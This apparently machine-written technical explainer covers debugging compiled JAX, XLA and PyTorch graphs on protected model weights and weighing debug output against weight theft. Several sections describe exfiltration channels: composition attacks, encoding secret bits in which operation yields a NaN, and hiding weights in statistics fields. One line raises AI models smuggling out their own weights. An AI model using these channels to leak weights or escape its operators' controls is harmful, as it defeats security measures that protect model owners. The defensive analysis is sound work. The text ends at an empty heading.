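# Debugging compiled graphs on protected model weights, and how much debug outputs can leak

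## What a researcher can see when a job fails on protected weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone with a copy needs little else to run the model. Some security designs therefore keep the weights inside a protected environment, a group of machines that hold them in readable form within a controlled boundary. Researchers may compute with these protected weights but may not read or copy them. They send in a compiled graph, which is a fixed list of operations on arrays of numbers, and get back arrays called returned tensors. When a job fails, nobody can attach a debugger from outside, so the researcher depends on debug output, meaning anything that leaves the environment to help explain a failure, from an error code to a file holding the whole memory of a crashed program. This output could also leak parts of the weights to a thief.

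Hardly any published work measures both how much debug outputs help engineers fix a failed job and how much they leak about the weights. Engineers who study failures usually have full access to the machines, and security researchers who study theft seldom consider how to debug a failed job. The evidence therefore has to come from related systems, several of which protect user data or signing keys instead of weights.

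### One job on two models

A large language model consists of layers. For each word or word fragment in a text, a layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by matrices of weights, applies some simple functions and outputs a new list. These intermediate lists are called activations, and their length is the model's width. Training also computes gradients, which are derivatives of the loss (a measure of the model's error) with respect to the weights or activations. Gradients give the direction to adjust each number.

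Suppose a researcher wants to find a direction in the activations that separates truthful answers from false ones. Her job records the activations after layer 20 for 500 prompts, scales each activation vector to length one, averages the truthful and false groups separately, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the difference to length one. She writes the job on a proxy model, a smaller, unprotected model with a width of 4,096, and it works. She then submits it to run on the protected weights, where the width is 8,192. The job returns an array of 8,192 entries, all "NaN" (not a number), the value a computer stores when an operation has no defined result.

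The job fails because a sum overflows. To find the length of a list, the job adds up the squares of its entries in a 16-bit number format that cannot hold anything above 65,504. If a typical activation has a size of 3, the squares add up to 36,864 on the proxy model and 73,728 on the protected one, where the sum overflows to infinity. Dividing every activation by infinity gives zero, so the averages and their difference are also zero, and the last step divides zero by zero. The resulting NaN appears several operations after the overflow, and nothing in the returned tensor shows where the error began. With a debugger, she would have found the infinity in minutes.

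### Where the print statements go

Research code is usually Python, and a Python program running beside the weights could open files or copy memory. Accepting graphs instead of programs is attractive because a graph that contains only tensor operations can do much less. Tracing software produces the graph by running the Python code once on placeholders and recording each operation the code applies to them.

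JAX's *Tracing*, a documentation page for a numerical library that Google develops, shows this on a function that adds 1 to each of two arrays and multiplies the results. In simplified notation, the recorded graph is:

```
inputs:  a (3 × 4 numbers), b (4 numbers)
c = a + 1
d = b + 1
e = c · d
output:  e (3 numbers)
```

Each array has a shape and a number format but no values yet. The example function also contains ordinary print statements. During tracing, they print a description of the placeholder, such as "32-bit numbers, 3 by 4". On the second call, they print nothing. Google's tutorial *Control JAX compilation with jax.jit* explains why by splitting a call into three phases. Python runs only in the tracing phase. A compiler then turns the graph into machine code for the chip, and later calls with the same shapes run that machine code directly. The print statements were instructions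 to Python, so they never entered the graph.

PyTorch, the other widely used library, handles the same statement differently. *Common Graph Breaks* (2025), from PyTorch's documentation, says the compiler splits the graph in two at a print statement, a log message or a line that reads a tensor's value, and lets ordinary Python run between the two parts. A researcher who has to submit one unbroken graph cannot use this method. PyTorch's *Toggling error_on_graph_break* (2025) describes an option that guarantees a single graph by stopping with an error at the first break. If she sets it, she must delete the print statements, have the compiler skip them or move them to the end.

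Both libraries offer ways to look inside a running graph. JAX's *Compiled prints and breakpoints* describes a special print command and a special breakpoint, both of which copy values from the chip to the host computer while the graph runs. An instruction that does this is called a host callback. Under a strict boundary, the operator has to forbid or confine host callbacks, because they pass values derived from the weights to ordinary code.

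Hardware can block the remaining ways to inspect a job. A trusted execution environment is a region of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. A paper on confidential inference from the AI company Anthropic lists breakpoints, traces and counters among the features such an environment disables. NVIDIA switches off the performance counters of its H100 chip in confidential mode because attackers could use them as a side channel, an indirect way of inferring secrets. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, firewalls also block its profiling tool, Nsight Systems, in this mode. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on but turns the protections off. Chip makers have so far offered either inspection or protection, but a researcher whose job fails only on the real weights needs some of both.

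### Four kinds of failure and the evidence each one needs

How much information she needs depends on how the job failed. She needs the least when the compiler rejects the job. If she had typed 4,096 into her code as a fixed width, the graph would have tried to multiply arrays with incompatible shapes, and the compiler would have rejected it before any weight entered the computation. The name of the operation and the two conflicting shapes are enough to explain such an error, and JAX's messages also give the line of source code. Tracing uses shapes and formats but no values, so if the operator tells her the shapes, she can reproduce the failure on her own machine with synthetic weights, which are made-up numbers in arrays of the right shapes. If the model's width is secret, an error message that contains 8,192 discloses it.

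Crashes and hangs come later, while the job runs. They make up a large share of the failures in published counts, all of which come from settings without this kind of boundary. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) counts 431 crashes among 705 failures that users of open models reported. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers three months of incidents across 778,135 training jobs, of which errors from the GPU software made up 36.1% and hangs 9.9%. When a failure came with an error message, engineers typically detected it in about a minute and located it in another 2 to 15 minutes. A hang produces no log entries until a timeout expires after 30 or 60 minutes, and one took more than an hour and a half to diagnose manually.

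An error code is also little help in telling whether the user's code or the infrastructure caused a crash. Wan and colleagues traced 62 illegal memory accesses in the largest ByteDance jobs and found that user code caused 41 and the infrastructure caused 21. A researcher who sees only the error code cannot tell whether to rewrite her graph or resubmit it unchanged. She needs at least the operation that was running, the memory in use and some sign of whether the same machine fails on other people's jobs.

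Non-finite numbers (infinities and NaNs) are rarer, accounting for 148 incidents, or 0.3%, in the ByteDance tally. They can cause a crash, for instance when a model tries to pick its next word from probabilities that contain a NaN, or they can pass unnoticed into the result, as in the job above. The most useful single fact is where the first one appeared. In a graph of 1,024 operations, 10 bits are enough to identify the operation, and the researcher in the example could diagnose the problem from those 10 bits. The location is not always enough, because bad data, a bug and a faulty chip can all produce a NaN. The ByteDance engineers once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find GPUs that miscalculated only occasionally.

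In the remaining cases, the job returns wrong results without an error. If the example job had skipped its final scaling step, it would have returned 8,192 zeros, and the researcher might have concluded that the protected model does not distinguish truth from falsehood. The software news site InfoQ (2025) reported that in 2025 a latent bug in XLA, the compiler that JAX uses, affected paying users' requests to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks. The compiler had mistranslated an operation that picks out the largest values in a list. Two unrelated bugs were degrading other Claude models in the same period, so the mixed symptoms did not point to a single cause.

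This kind of failure has no error code, so the researcher has to compare values from inside the suspect run with values from a trusted run. The researcher places taps, points at which the graph records an intermediate value, and looks for the first one where the runs disagree. Recording full activations after a single layer, for 500 prompts of 100 word fragments each, takes about 819 megabytes at a width of 8,192, enough space for six of the model's own 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrices. Testing on a proxy model reduces the need for such dumps but doesn't remove it, since Wan and colleagues report code errors that small-scale tests cannot detect.

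### Who the boundary is meant to stop

An operator who refuses to release 819 megabytes is trying to prevent theft of the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, argues for guarding weights above all else, because training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing, data and know-how, and the weights contain the result. A thief who has them needs only the model's architecture, which is hard to keep secret, and enough computing power to run it. RAND also observed that most uses of the weights do not require free read access, so it recommended interfaces that let staff work with weights while making them hard to copy.

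Its list of 38 ways to steal weights includes hacking, bribery, extortion and tampering with machine-learning software before it reaches the company. The most capable attacker is a state. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed to counter operations equivalent to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It also classes AI models that might try to smuggle out their own weights as insider threats, which matters wherever AI systems write the research code.

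From within the protected environment, an insider and a hacked laptop look the same, because both submit graphs under a real employee's name. The employee may not know about the attack. RAND stresses that spies can hide their identity and aims, so that the person helping them believes the request is legitimate. A corrupted software library could also add operations to an honest researcher's graph without anyone's help.

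Inspecting the output doesn't reliably distinguish an honest researcher from a thief either. The example job returns 8,192 numbers of 16 bits, about 16 kilobytes. One row of an 8,192-wide weight matrix has the same length and format, so 8,192 jobs that each returned a row would carry out the whole matrix. A reviewer would notice a graph that simply copied a row, but a thief could have one job return an activation with the row added to it and another return the activation alone, then subtract the two outside the protected system. Thiergart and colleagues call combining authorised operations in this way a composition attack, and they note that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it. Their standard lets only signed code run next to the weights, but a signature can't establish what the person submitting a job will do with the answers. The operator therefore has to set the rules for debug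 output as if every graph came from a thief, and honest researchers have to debug under those rules.

### Exact weights, copied behaviour, small secrets

How strict the rules must be depends on what the thief wants. A frontier model's exact weights occupy terabytes, so a limit on total output, like the one the SL5 draft sets, can make stealing them slow even when nobody notices the theft. The limit must cover debug output as well as results, or the thief will use error messages instead.

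An attacker can also copy a model's behaviour without copying its weights, by training a second model to imitate the first one's answers. This is called distillation. The second model has its own weights, possibly far fewer, so the size of the original doesn't directly indicate how much output the attacker needs. RAND lists distillation as a separate attack, and Thiergart and colleagues include a model's outputs among the assets to protect because of this risk. Debug output can make distillation easier, because activations and exact probabilities give more detail about the model's computation than its text does.

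Volume limits hardly protect small secrets, such as a model's width, number of layers and arrangement of operations. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the concern to the techniques behind a model, which are compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and which the weights can partly reveal. Encryption keys are even smaller. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, the same space as 16 entries in the example's returned tensor. Tensor operations normally cannot reach the memory that holds a key, but a crash file that copies a program's entire memory may well contain it.

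A thief could use even the 10 bits that located the first NaN. They could write a graph in which a secret value determines which of the 1,024 operations divides by zero, so that the error report reveals 10 bits of that value. Extracting a terabyte of weights this way would take 800 billion failed jobs, but extracting a 256-bit secret that the graph can read would take 26. That many failures would not be unusual for someone learning a new system.

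Engineers ordinarily work with far more output than those 10 bits. In *L4*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 428 failed training jobs on a commercial cloud platform and found that engineers had to read through logs by hand in 89.9% of cases. One large job can write several terabytes of raw logs a day, roughly the size of a frontier model, and only a small part of them helps with the diagnosis. An operator deciding what to let through has to weigh how much each byte of output helps with diagnosis against what else it could carry.

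## JAX: printing values and checking for errors inside compiled code

Suppose the researcher whose job returned 8,192 NaNs wrote it in JAX. JAX's *Introduction to debugging* covers five tools she could use on her own machine: a print command, a general-purpose callback, a breakpoint, a switch that halts the program when a NaN appears, and checkify, which adds error checks to a function. If only tensors may leave the protected environment, checkify is the only one that still works as designed. The others depend on ordinary code running on the host computer or on the original Python program, neither of which she has here.

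### How a printed value leaves the chip

She suspects the sum of squares, so she adds the line `jax.debug.print("sum: {}", s)` to her function. This command is a thin wrapper around `jax.debug.callback`, which takes any Python function and the values to pass to it. JAX's *External callbacks* and the library's other guides describe what happens next, which comes to five steps:

1. During tracing, JAX adds an operation to the graph. Its input is `s`, and it contains a pointer (a memory address) to the Python function that will do the printing.
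2. The compiler produces machine code for the accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that does the arithmetic. At this point in the code, `s` has to exist as a complete array in memory.
3. When the job runs, the accelerator computes `s` and copies it to the host.
4. The host process receives `s` as an ordinary array and calls the Python function with it.
5. The function prints the text. It cannot pass anything back to the graph, which may already have finished.

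If the host is outside the protected environment, the value has left by step 3, whatever the Python function does with it. The value `s` could be a weight matrix instead of a harmless sum. If the matrix is spread over many chips, printing it first gathers the pieces on a single device, according to the JAX documentation, so one line of code would collect the matrix and export it.

If the host is inside the protected boundary, the copied values stay inside too, but the host then runs a Python function chosen by the researcher next to the weights. The operator accepted only graphs to avoid this. The operator could allow one fixed function and filter its output, much as Apple filters production logs in its Private Cloud Compute.

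Callbacks are hard to send to another machine with a graph anyway. JAX's *Persistent compilation cache* notes that the pointer from step 1 changes from run to run, so JAX does not cache compiled functions that contain host callbacks. The pointer is a bigger problem for someone submitting graphs, because it refers to memory in her own Python process, and on the operator's machine the same address holds something else or nothing.

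JAX officially supports saving a traced function as a file and running it elsewhere without the Python program. By default, the exporter rejects most custom calls, which invoke C++ functions outside the graph, and accepts only a listed set that JAX promises to keep stable. This check exists for compatibility, and the person exporting the graph can switch it off. JAX's *Exporting and serializing staged-out computations* warns that the file must come from a trusted source, because running it may execute any custom call registered in the library. The exported object also lists the graph's side effects, but whoever submits the file controls that list. An operator who assumes that any graph might come from someone trying to steal the weights must therefore enforce a separate list of permitted operations on receiving the file.

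At least one commercial platform already runs JAX without host callbacks. AWS Neuron's *Component Release Notes for JAX NeuronX*, which cover the software for Amazon's own AI chips, list the missing callbacks as a known issue in the September 2025 release.

Callbacks also produce unreliable logs. JAX doesn't guarantee that a debug callback will run, so a missing line in the log doesn't prove that the program never reached that point. Two prints that don't depend on each other can appear in either order, because the compiled graph preserves the dependencies between values but not the order of the Python lines. JAX can enforce the original order, but not when the code runs in parallel.

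### Breakpoints and the NaN switch

`jax.debug.breakpoint` uses the same callback to pause the program and open a prompt where the researcher can inspect values and then resume, though she cannot step through the code line by line. She can also set it to open only when a value is infinite or NaN. This would suit her problem well, but it is the worst of the callback tools for an operator, since it may copy every intermediate value in the program to the host. JAX's *Change log* also lists a change for the next release that restricts the debugger's web version to the local machine by default, to avoid "inadvertently opening a port to the world".

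When the `jax_debug_nans` switch is on, JAX checks the output of each compiled function for NaNs. If it finds one, it runs the function again one operation at a time until it reaches the operation responsible. The researcher can check for NaNs herself, because they are in her returned tensor. To rerun the function this way, she would need her Python program on the machine that holds the weights. An operator could build an equivalent that steps through the submitted graph inside the protected environment and returns only the number of the failing operation.

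In her case that number would point to the final division instead of the overflow. JAX has a second switch for infinities, but an infinity often disappears before it reaches the output, as hers did when the job divided by it. The JAX documentation therefore suggests combining that switch with a setting that turns off compilation, but someone who must submit a compiled graph can't use that setting.

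Running the operations one at a time can also make the fault disappear. If a NaN arises only in the compiled version, JAX prints a warning and lets the program continue.

### Returning the error as a value

In the language that XLA compiles, no operation can raise an error. JAX's *The checkify transformation* shows how to manage without one, using a function that takes a logarithm and so needs a positive input. In simplified notation:

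```
input:   x
error  = (x ≤ 0)
result = log(x)
output:  error, result
```

The comparison is an ordinary operation and `error` is an ordinary value, so the graph needs no callback. Code outside the graph reads `error` after the job finishes and handles it.

Passing errors from one function to the next by hand becomes tedious in a long program, so Checkify rewrites the code to do it automatically. It turns each check into a comparison, merges the result with a running error value, and returns that value alongside the function's normal output. On request, it also checks every operation for NaNs, divisions by zero and out-of-range indexes. The error message gives the first error that occurred, with the operation and the line of source code.

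Libraries built on JAX follow the same pattern. Chex uses checkify to run assertions inside compiled functions, such as checking that every number in a set of arrays is finite. *Runtime Assertions*, from the simulation library kups, gives the example of a list that outgrows the array reserved for it. Compiled code can't enlarge the array, so kups detects the problem inside the graph and handles it outside.

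With the automatic checks, the researcher would again learn only about the final division. JAX has no automatic check for infinities, so she has to write her own check that the sum of squares is finite. If she guessed the right place to look, a single bit would then confirm the overflow. The message text doesn't have to cross the boundary if she can match a returned error code to the right check on her own machine. JAX 0.11.2, released in September 2026, should make this easier because the same program now always gets the same codes.

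The automatic checks also cover gradients, where the failing operation may not appear in the researcher's code. For the gradient of x / (1 + √x) at x = 0, checkify reports a NaN from a multiplication, although the function itself contains no multiplication. The NaN arises because the gradient calculation multiplies zero by the derivative of √x, which is infinite at zero.

Checkify errors can leak more than they may seem to. The author of the graph can insert chosen run-time values into an error message, as in "index needs to be non-negative, got -2", and can also control how many errors are returned. If the researcher adds the checks before she vectorises the function over her 500 prompts, each prompt gets its own error value, and she can see which ones failed. If she vectorises first, all 500 prompts share one error value. An operator therefore has to limit the error output as strictly as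 any other returned tensor.

Checkify cannot catch hangs. *Runtime errors*, from the JAX library Equinox, points out that checkify raises errors only at the end of the compiled region. If a loop is meant to count up to a limit but has a negative step, it never ends, so checkify never raises the error. For such cases, the operator needs a timeout outside the graph, and the researcher may learn only that the time ran out.

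Checkify may not work everywhere. AWS Neuron lists it among the features that stop working without host callbacks, which seems to conflict with JAX's description of errors as ordinary outputs. A researcher can avoid this uncertainty by building a flag by hand from comparisons.

### How a tap changes the program

Recording an intermediate value changes the program that the compiler receives. XLA saves time through fusion, which combines several operations into one piece of machine code. In JAX's example, a layer multiplies its input by weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero. Fused code can pass each number straight from one operation to the next, so the array of intermediate results doesn't have to be stored in memory. Printing that array forces the compiler to materialise it, or store it in full. This can slow the program down, use more memory and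 change the numbers, because XLA may group the operations differently. A breakpoint changes the program more because it materialises every value in the call stack.

The sum of squares shows how this could mislead her. Inside a fused operation, a chip may keep a running sum in a 32-bit format and round it to 16 bits only when storing the result. If the compiler had fused the sum with the square root that follows, the job would have worked, because 73,728 would never have had to fit into 16 bits and its square root, about 272, fits easily. A tap on the sum could then have forced the chip to store it in 16 bits, causing the overflow that the tap was meant to detect. A tap can also make a fault disappear by breaking up a fusion that the compiler had got wrong.

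The JAX documentation gives this warning about prints and breakpoints, but a full activation dump should have the same effect, because a returned tensor must also exist in memory. A tap that returns only a summary, such as whether all the values are finite, probably disturbs the compiled program less, because the compiler can fuse the summary with the operation that produces the values. The summary still adds some computation, and the documentation warns that a NaN check on every operation adds a lot.

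The simplest precaution is to leave a few summary taps in the program permanently, so that they are already in place when a failure occurs. If the researcher adds a tap only after a failure, she should first confirm that the failure still occurs. If it doesn't, the fault probably depends on how the compiler groups or rounds operations, and she can investigate it by replaying the graph on synthetic weights.

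### Finding one NaN among 768 taps

Permanent taps need a fixed format. Many programs use structured logging, where each log entry is a set of agreed fields instead of free text. A graph can do the same by returning an extra tensor with one row per tap. The row's position identifies the layer and tap, so its fields could be just the training step, a flag that is 1 if all values are finite, the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and the largest absolute value.

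The shapes in a compiled graph are fixed, so the operator knows the exact size of this log before the job starts. Unlike printed lines, its rows cannot arrive out of order. The format limits how much data leaves, but a graph written to steal weights could still put them in the field meant for the norm. Overflow is also a risk if a tap adds up the squares in a 16-bit format, as happened in the researcher's job, so the tap should use 32 bits.

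Take a larger model, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which processes 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Each layer contains an attention operation, in which tokens draw on earlier tokens. It compares a list of numbers called a query, computed for one token, with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and uses the resulting scores to average a third set of lists, the values. The researcher places eight taps in each layer: after the first normalisation, on the queries, on the keys, on the values, after attention, after the second normalisation, after the feed-forward block that follows, and at the layer's output. That makes 768 taps, and the size of their output depends on what each one records:

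| What each tap records | Size per tap | Size for all 768 taps, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Finite flag | 1 bit | 96 bytes |
| Six 4-byte statistics | 24 bytes | about 18 KB |
| Full activation dump in 2-byte numbers | about 201 MB | about 155 GB |

The six statistics might be the norm, the largest absolute value, the minimum, the mean, the standard deviation and the number of non-finite entries. The flags fit into 96 bytes only if the graph packs them eight to a byte. In the usual design, a model of this shape has about 174 billion weights, which take up 348 GB in 2-byte numbers. Full dumps from three steps would be larger than the model.

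Suppose the loss is NaN. The researcher reads the flags in the order the model computes the values. The first 324 are 1. The 325th, after attention in layer 41, is 0, and so are all the later ones, because any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN. The queries, keys and values in layer 41 are finite, so the first NaN arose inside that layer's attention operation. The researcher has used 96 bytes of flags to narrow the search from the whole model to a few operations.

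Judging by the statistics, a possible cause is overflow in layer 41's attention scores. To compute a score, this model multiplies 128 entries of a query by the matching entries of a key and adds up the products. In most layers the largest entry is about 8, so no score can exceed about 128 × 8 × 8 = 8,192. In layer 41 the largest entry in both the queries and the keys is 30, which raises the limit to 115,200, well above the 16-bit maximum of 65,504. If a score overflows to infinity, the next operation subtracts the largest score from every score, and infinity minus infinity is NaN.

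This shows only that an overflow was possible. The researcher then resubmits the job with one full dump, taken after attention in layer 41. Each row of the dump belongs to one token, so she can see which tokens contain NaNs. If only one does, the likely cause is its query. If the NaNs begin at one token and affect many of the later ones, the likely cause is that token's key, because attention compares every later token's query with it. The dump takes 201 MB, 1/768 of the space needed to dump every tap.

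She could have asked for less. At the same tap, one flag per token showing whether its values are finite takes 1,024 bytes in total and also identifies which tokens failed. The query and key of a suspect token would add 24,576 bytes each. But every further question requires another run on expensive machines with a slightly different compiled program, and an intermittent fault may not come back. The full dump lets her look for patterns she hadn't thought to ask about. It could also leak much more of the operator's weights, since 201 MB could hold two-thirds of one of the model's 12,288 by 12,288 weight matrices, while the per-token flags could hold 512 weights.

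## XLA and PyTorch: replaying a failed graph on synthetic or real data

Each question the researcher investigated with taps required another run on the protected machines. She could avoid those runs by reproducing the failure on her own machine, where she can attach any debugger. Engineers call this replay. They rerun a recorded graph on either the failed job's inputs or synthetic ones. Replaying on synthetic inputs moves no weights off the protected machines, but it helps only if it reproduces the failure, and some failures depend on the real values.

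### What XLA writes to disk

XLA represents a program in a form called HLO (High-level Optimizer), a list of tensor operations that isn't yet tied to a particular chip. An engineer can set a flag that makes XLA dump this list, or write it to files, at several points during compilation. OpenXLA's *Dump HLO & LLO computations*, a guide from the project that maintains the compiler, describes the files:

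| Dump | What it contains | What it could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Graph before optimisation | The operations as JAX produced them, with shapes and number formats | The model's dimensions |
| Graph after optimisation | Fused and rearranged operations, with their memory layout | How the operator divides the model among chips |
| Memory reports | The size and position of each array in memory | The machines' capacity and the model's size |
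| Low-level TPU code | Instructions for Google's TPU chips, at up to 41 stages in the guide's example | Details of the chip and its tuning |
| Snapshot | The graph together with its inputs | The weights, if they are inputs |

By default, XLA dumps the graph before and after optimisation. The graph from before optimisation contains little that the researcher didn't submit. The optimised graph could help her see whether the compiler fused the sum of squares with the square root, which determines whether her job overflows.

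A small graph shows how much a snapshot adds. Suppose it multiplies 500 activations by one weight matrix. In simplified notation, an ordinary dump contains:

```
x = parameter 0   (500 × 8192, 16-bit)
w = parameter 1   (8192 × 8192, 16-bit)
y = x · w
output:  y
```

These lines take up about a hundred bytes. An XLA snapshot, called an HloSnapshot, stores the same graph plus the values of its inputs, `x` and `w`, which adds 8 megabytes of activations and 134 megabytes of weights. For a full forward pass of the model with 174 billion weights, a snapshot would contain all 348 gigabytes of weights and about 33 kilobytes of numbers representing the text.

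Weights can also enter a graph as constants. If a Python function uses an array without taking it as an argument, JAX builds the array into the graph. The JAX change *Warn on excessive captured constants* describes accidentally capturing model weights as a common cause of slow compilation. By default, the warning it added appears only when captured constants total more than 2 GB, so 14 of the 134-megabyte matrices could enter a graph without triggering it.

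OpenXLA's guide doesn't specify whether ordinary text dumps print such constants in full. MLIR, a related compiler toolkit, has an option that prints "..." in place of large arrays. Riddle added it in *Add a flag to the AsmPrinter for eliding large ElementsAttrs* because printing everything made debugging slow. The person who prints the graph chooses the size limit, so the option gives no security guarantee. A dump in a structured format, meant for another program to load and run, presumably has to keep the constants.

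The researcher can't capture the protected weights herself, because she traces her function on a machine that doesn't have them. But the operator's own software might build the weights into the graph as constants before compiling it, so that the compiler can optimise for fixed values. Even a dump without inputs could then contain weights. An operator who wants to release dumps should therefore make them from a graph that takes the weights as arguments, and check that it contains no constants beyond those the researcher submitted.

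### Running the dump again

The standard replay tool is `run_hlo_module`. According to OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling*, it takes a graph from before optimisation and by default does three things: it compiles the graph, runs it, and compares the result with that of a reference interpreter, a separate implementation of the same operations. What it runs the graph on depends on the file:

1. If the researcher supplies an ordinary dump, the tool fills the inputs with fake data of the right shapes and formats.
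2. If she supplies a snapshot, the tool uses the inputs stored in it.
3. If she supplies a snapshot and adds the option `--force_fake_data`, the tool ignores the stored inputs and uses fake ones.

The third option doesn't make a snapshot safe to release, because the file still contains the weights. The operator has to remove them before the file crosses the boundary, and the result is an ordinary dump.

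A mismatch between the compiled graph's output and the interpreter's suggests a compiler bug. The researcher's overflow would probably not cause a mismatch. Her graph computes the sum in 16 bits, so an interpreter that follows the graph exactly should overflow too, and both results would be NaN. That agreement would still help her, because it suggests that the cause is in her graph or her data.

With fake data she might not see a NaN. A sum of 8,192 squares exceeds 65,504 only if the typical entry is larger than about 2.83. If the fake entries have a typical size of 1, the sum is 8,192 and the job works, as it did on the proxy model.

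Other tools help her narrow down a failure she can reproduce. `isolate_hlo` copies one operation and its context into a smaller graph. `hlo-opt` runs individual compiler passes, the successive steps that rewrite the graph, so she can find the one that crashes. It can also compile for a GPU on a machine without one, if she gives it a text file describing the chip.

One complication is autotuning, in which the compiler times several versions of an operation on the real chip and keeps the fastest. Without the chip, she has to turn autotuning off or load saved results. In OpenXLA's example, the saved results contain shapes, running times and settings, but no input values. An operator could release results like these so that her compiler makes the same choices as the one inside the environment.

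### PyTorch's return to real tensors

The best evidence on the limits of fake data comes from PyTorch's minifier, a tool that searches for the smallest part of a graph that still fails. It uses bisection, removing part of the graph, running the rest, and keeping the smaller version if it still fails. *PyTorch 2.0 Troubleshooting (old)* (Lazos, 2025) shows the minifier reducing a five-layer program to the single operation that broke the compiler. An accuracy mode does the same for graphs that run without an error but give different numbers after compilation.

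PyTorch's minifier used to fill every extracted graph with random data. The 2023 post *Major updates to the after AOT accuracy minifier!* reports that this "often would cause the bug to go away", so the developers changed the default to save the real input tensors to disk. The post gives no failure rate, and it concerns accuracy bugs, which are more likely than crashes to depend on particular values. Still, the developers, who had no secrecy rule to satisfy, were willing to store large files to reproduce bugs.

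The saved tensors include the weights. The minifier's source code in version 2.6, PyTorch's *after_aot.py*, works on graphs in which an earlier stage has already turned all the model's parameters into inputs. What it stores depends on the kind of failure the engineer is looking for:

| Failure | Inputs stored with the graph |
|---|---|
| The compiler crashes | Usually placeholders with shapes and formats only |
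| The compiled graph raises an error while running | Placeholders only |
| The whole program may crash without an error message | Real tensors, written before each run |
| The compiled graph gives inaccurate results | Real tensors |

The minifier saves the tensors in a separate folder, and the extracted program still runs if the folder is missing. An operator could therefore release the program and keep the folder inside the environment. The minifier also leaves out large captured constants but writes small ones into the program text. On replay, it fills the large constants with random data and prints a warning that this may affect the result.

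The operator can also run the minifier next to the real weights and release only the reduced graph. Each step of the search then depends on the weights, so a malicious graph could encode a secret through the choice of operations that survive. The operator has to count the reduced graph as debug output, even if it is short. The reduced graph can also mislead an honest researcher, because the minifier sometimes isolated an unrelated fault. The 2023 update made the minifier stricter by requiring the compiled graph to have a larger error than the original, with both measured against a 64-bit run.

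PyTorch's post also describes an "analyze" command, which compares intermediate values with a trusted run and lists where they diverge. Because the compiler fuses operations, there is a value to compare only about once every ten operations. If an operator returned only the first divergence, the researcher would have about ten operations to examine.

PyTorch still uses both real and made-up inputs. It labels Lazos' guide outdated but keeps it as the main resource on the minifier, and the guide's example programs still fill their inputs with random tensors. For compiler problems, PyTorch's developers ask for a different kind of file, made with a setting called TORCH_TRACE that records each stage of compilation. A program called tlparse turns the record into a report. PyTorch's *tlparse / TORCH_TRACE* (2025) warns that the record contains all the model's code but not its weights. One of the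 files is a runnable copy of the graph with dummy inputs. An operator could release such a record if the model's architecture isn't secret, but would still need to check small constants in the graph.

### What synthetic weights reproduce and what they miss

Synthetic weights reliably reproduce shape errors and many compiler crashes, because these don't depend on the weights' values. PyTorch can check shapes with fake tensors that contain no numbers. Synthetic weights should also reproduce most memory failures if the researcher has the same chips and compiler settings, since an array's size depends on its shape and format.

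Some miscompilations also appear on made-up inputs. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes testing ptxas, the Nvidia program that produces the final machine code for its GPUs, on randomly generated programs. Three days of testing produced 40 programs that ptxas translated wrongly, and a week later there were about 80, though some probably share a cause. Many reduced to ordinary-looking sequences of instructions. So a researcher might find a compiler bug without any weights. Finding the particular bug that broke her job is harder, because that bug may appear only with her graph, her batch size and values like the real ones.

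If a failure depends on particular values, a replay with random weights will reproduce it only by chance. Overflow is one such failure, and rounding error caused by outliers is another. Suppose a graph stores a list of activations as 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, with one scale for the whole list. If the largest activation is 4, the steps between neighbouring values are about 0.03 wide, and an entry of 1 is stored accurately. If a trained model produces one activation of 300, the steps become about 2.4 wide and every entry of size 1 rounds to zero. Random weights are unlikely to produce such an outlier, so a replay with them would probably not show this error.

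Ties are harder to anticipate. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in AI, probabilities of 0.4004 and 0.4009 both round to 0.40039. If an operation has to select the larger one, two versions of the compiled code may break the tie differently. Which probabilities tie, if any, depends on the weights.

In some models the values also decide which parts of the network run. A mixture-of-experts layer has many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Suppose 8,192 tokens each go to one of 64 experts, and the program reserves space for 256 tokens per expert. If the made-up weights spread the tokens at random, each expert gets about 128, give or take 11, and the space never runs out. The trained model may send 600 similar tokens to the same expert, and the program then drops 344 of them or fails.

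### Made-up weights that resemble the real ones

The researcher could imitate the real weights better if the operator gave her the norm of each large matrix. She could then scale each random matrix to the right norm and run the job again. The model with 174 billion weights has six large matrices in each of its 96 layers, so the norms, at 4 bytes each, would take up 2,304 bytes.

Two matrices with the same norm can stretch vectors by very different amounts. A random 12,288 by 12,288 matrix multiplies a vector's length by at most about 1/55 of the matrix's norm. If all the rows of the matrix point in the same direction, it multiplies the length of vectors in that direction by the full norm. Trained matrices fall between these extremes, and successive layers can reinforce one another in ways that random matrices don't. Activations in the replay may therefore stay small where the real ones overflow.

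Finer statistics improve the imitation but disclose more. One norm for each row of every matrix would take about 42 MB. To reproduce individual outliers, the operator could release the largest 0.1% of the weights with their positions, which would take about 1 GB. These would be real weights, probably among the ones a thief most wants, because crude compression often damages a model by distorting its outliers.

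A researcher who can request the norm of any set of weights can request it for a single weight, which gives her that weight's absolute value. She could hide the request with a composition attack, asking for the norm of a full row and then of the same row without one entry. An operator can prevent this by publishing one fixed list of statistics per model, computed once and identical for everyone.

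Statistics on activations are often more useful for debugging, and the researcher may already have them from her permanent taps. Suppose a single 4-byte norm from a tap shows that the activations after layer 20 have a typical size of 3. That is enough for her to cut the graph there, feed in random activations of size 3, and reproduce the overflow in the sum without imitating the first 20 layers.

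The overflow in layer 41 of the larger model is less straightforward. The taps recorded a largest entry of 30 in both the queries and the keys. A synthetic query and key that each have a single entry of 30, in the same position, produce an attention score of only 900. To exceed 65,504, both lists must have entries of this size, with matching signs, in at least 73 of the 128 positions. The researcher can construct such a pair and confirm that the graph returns a NaN. This proves that her explanation is possible, but she needs evidence from the real run to establish that it is correct.

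### The bug that changed when engineers looked at it

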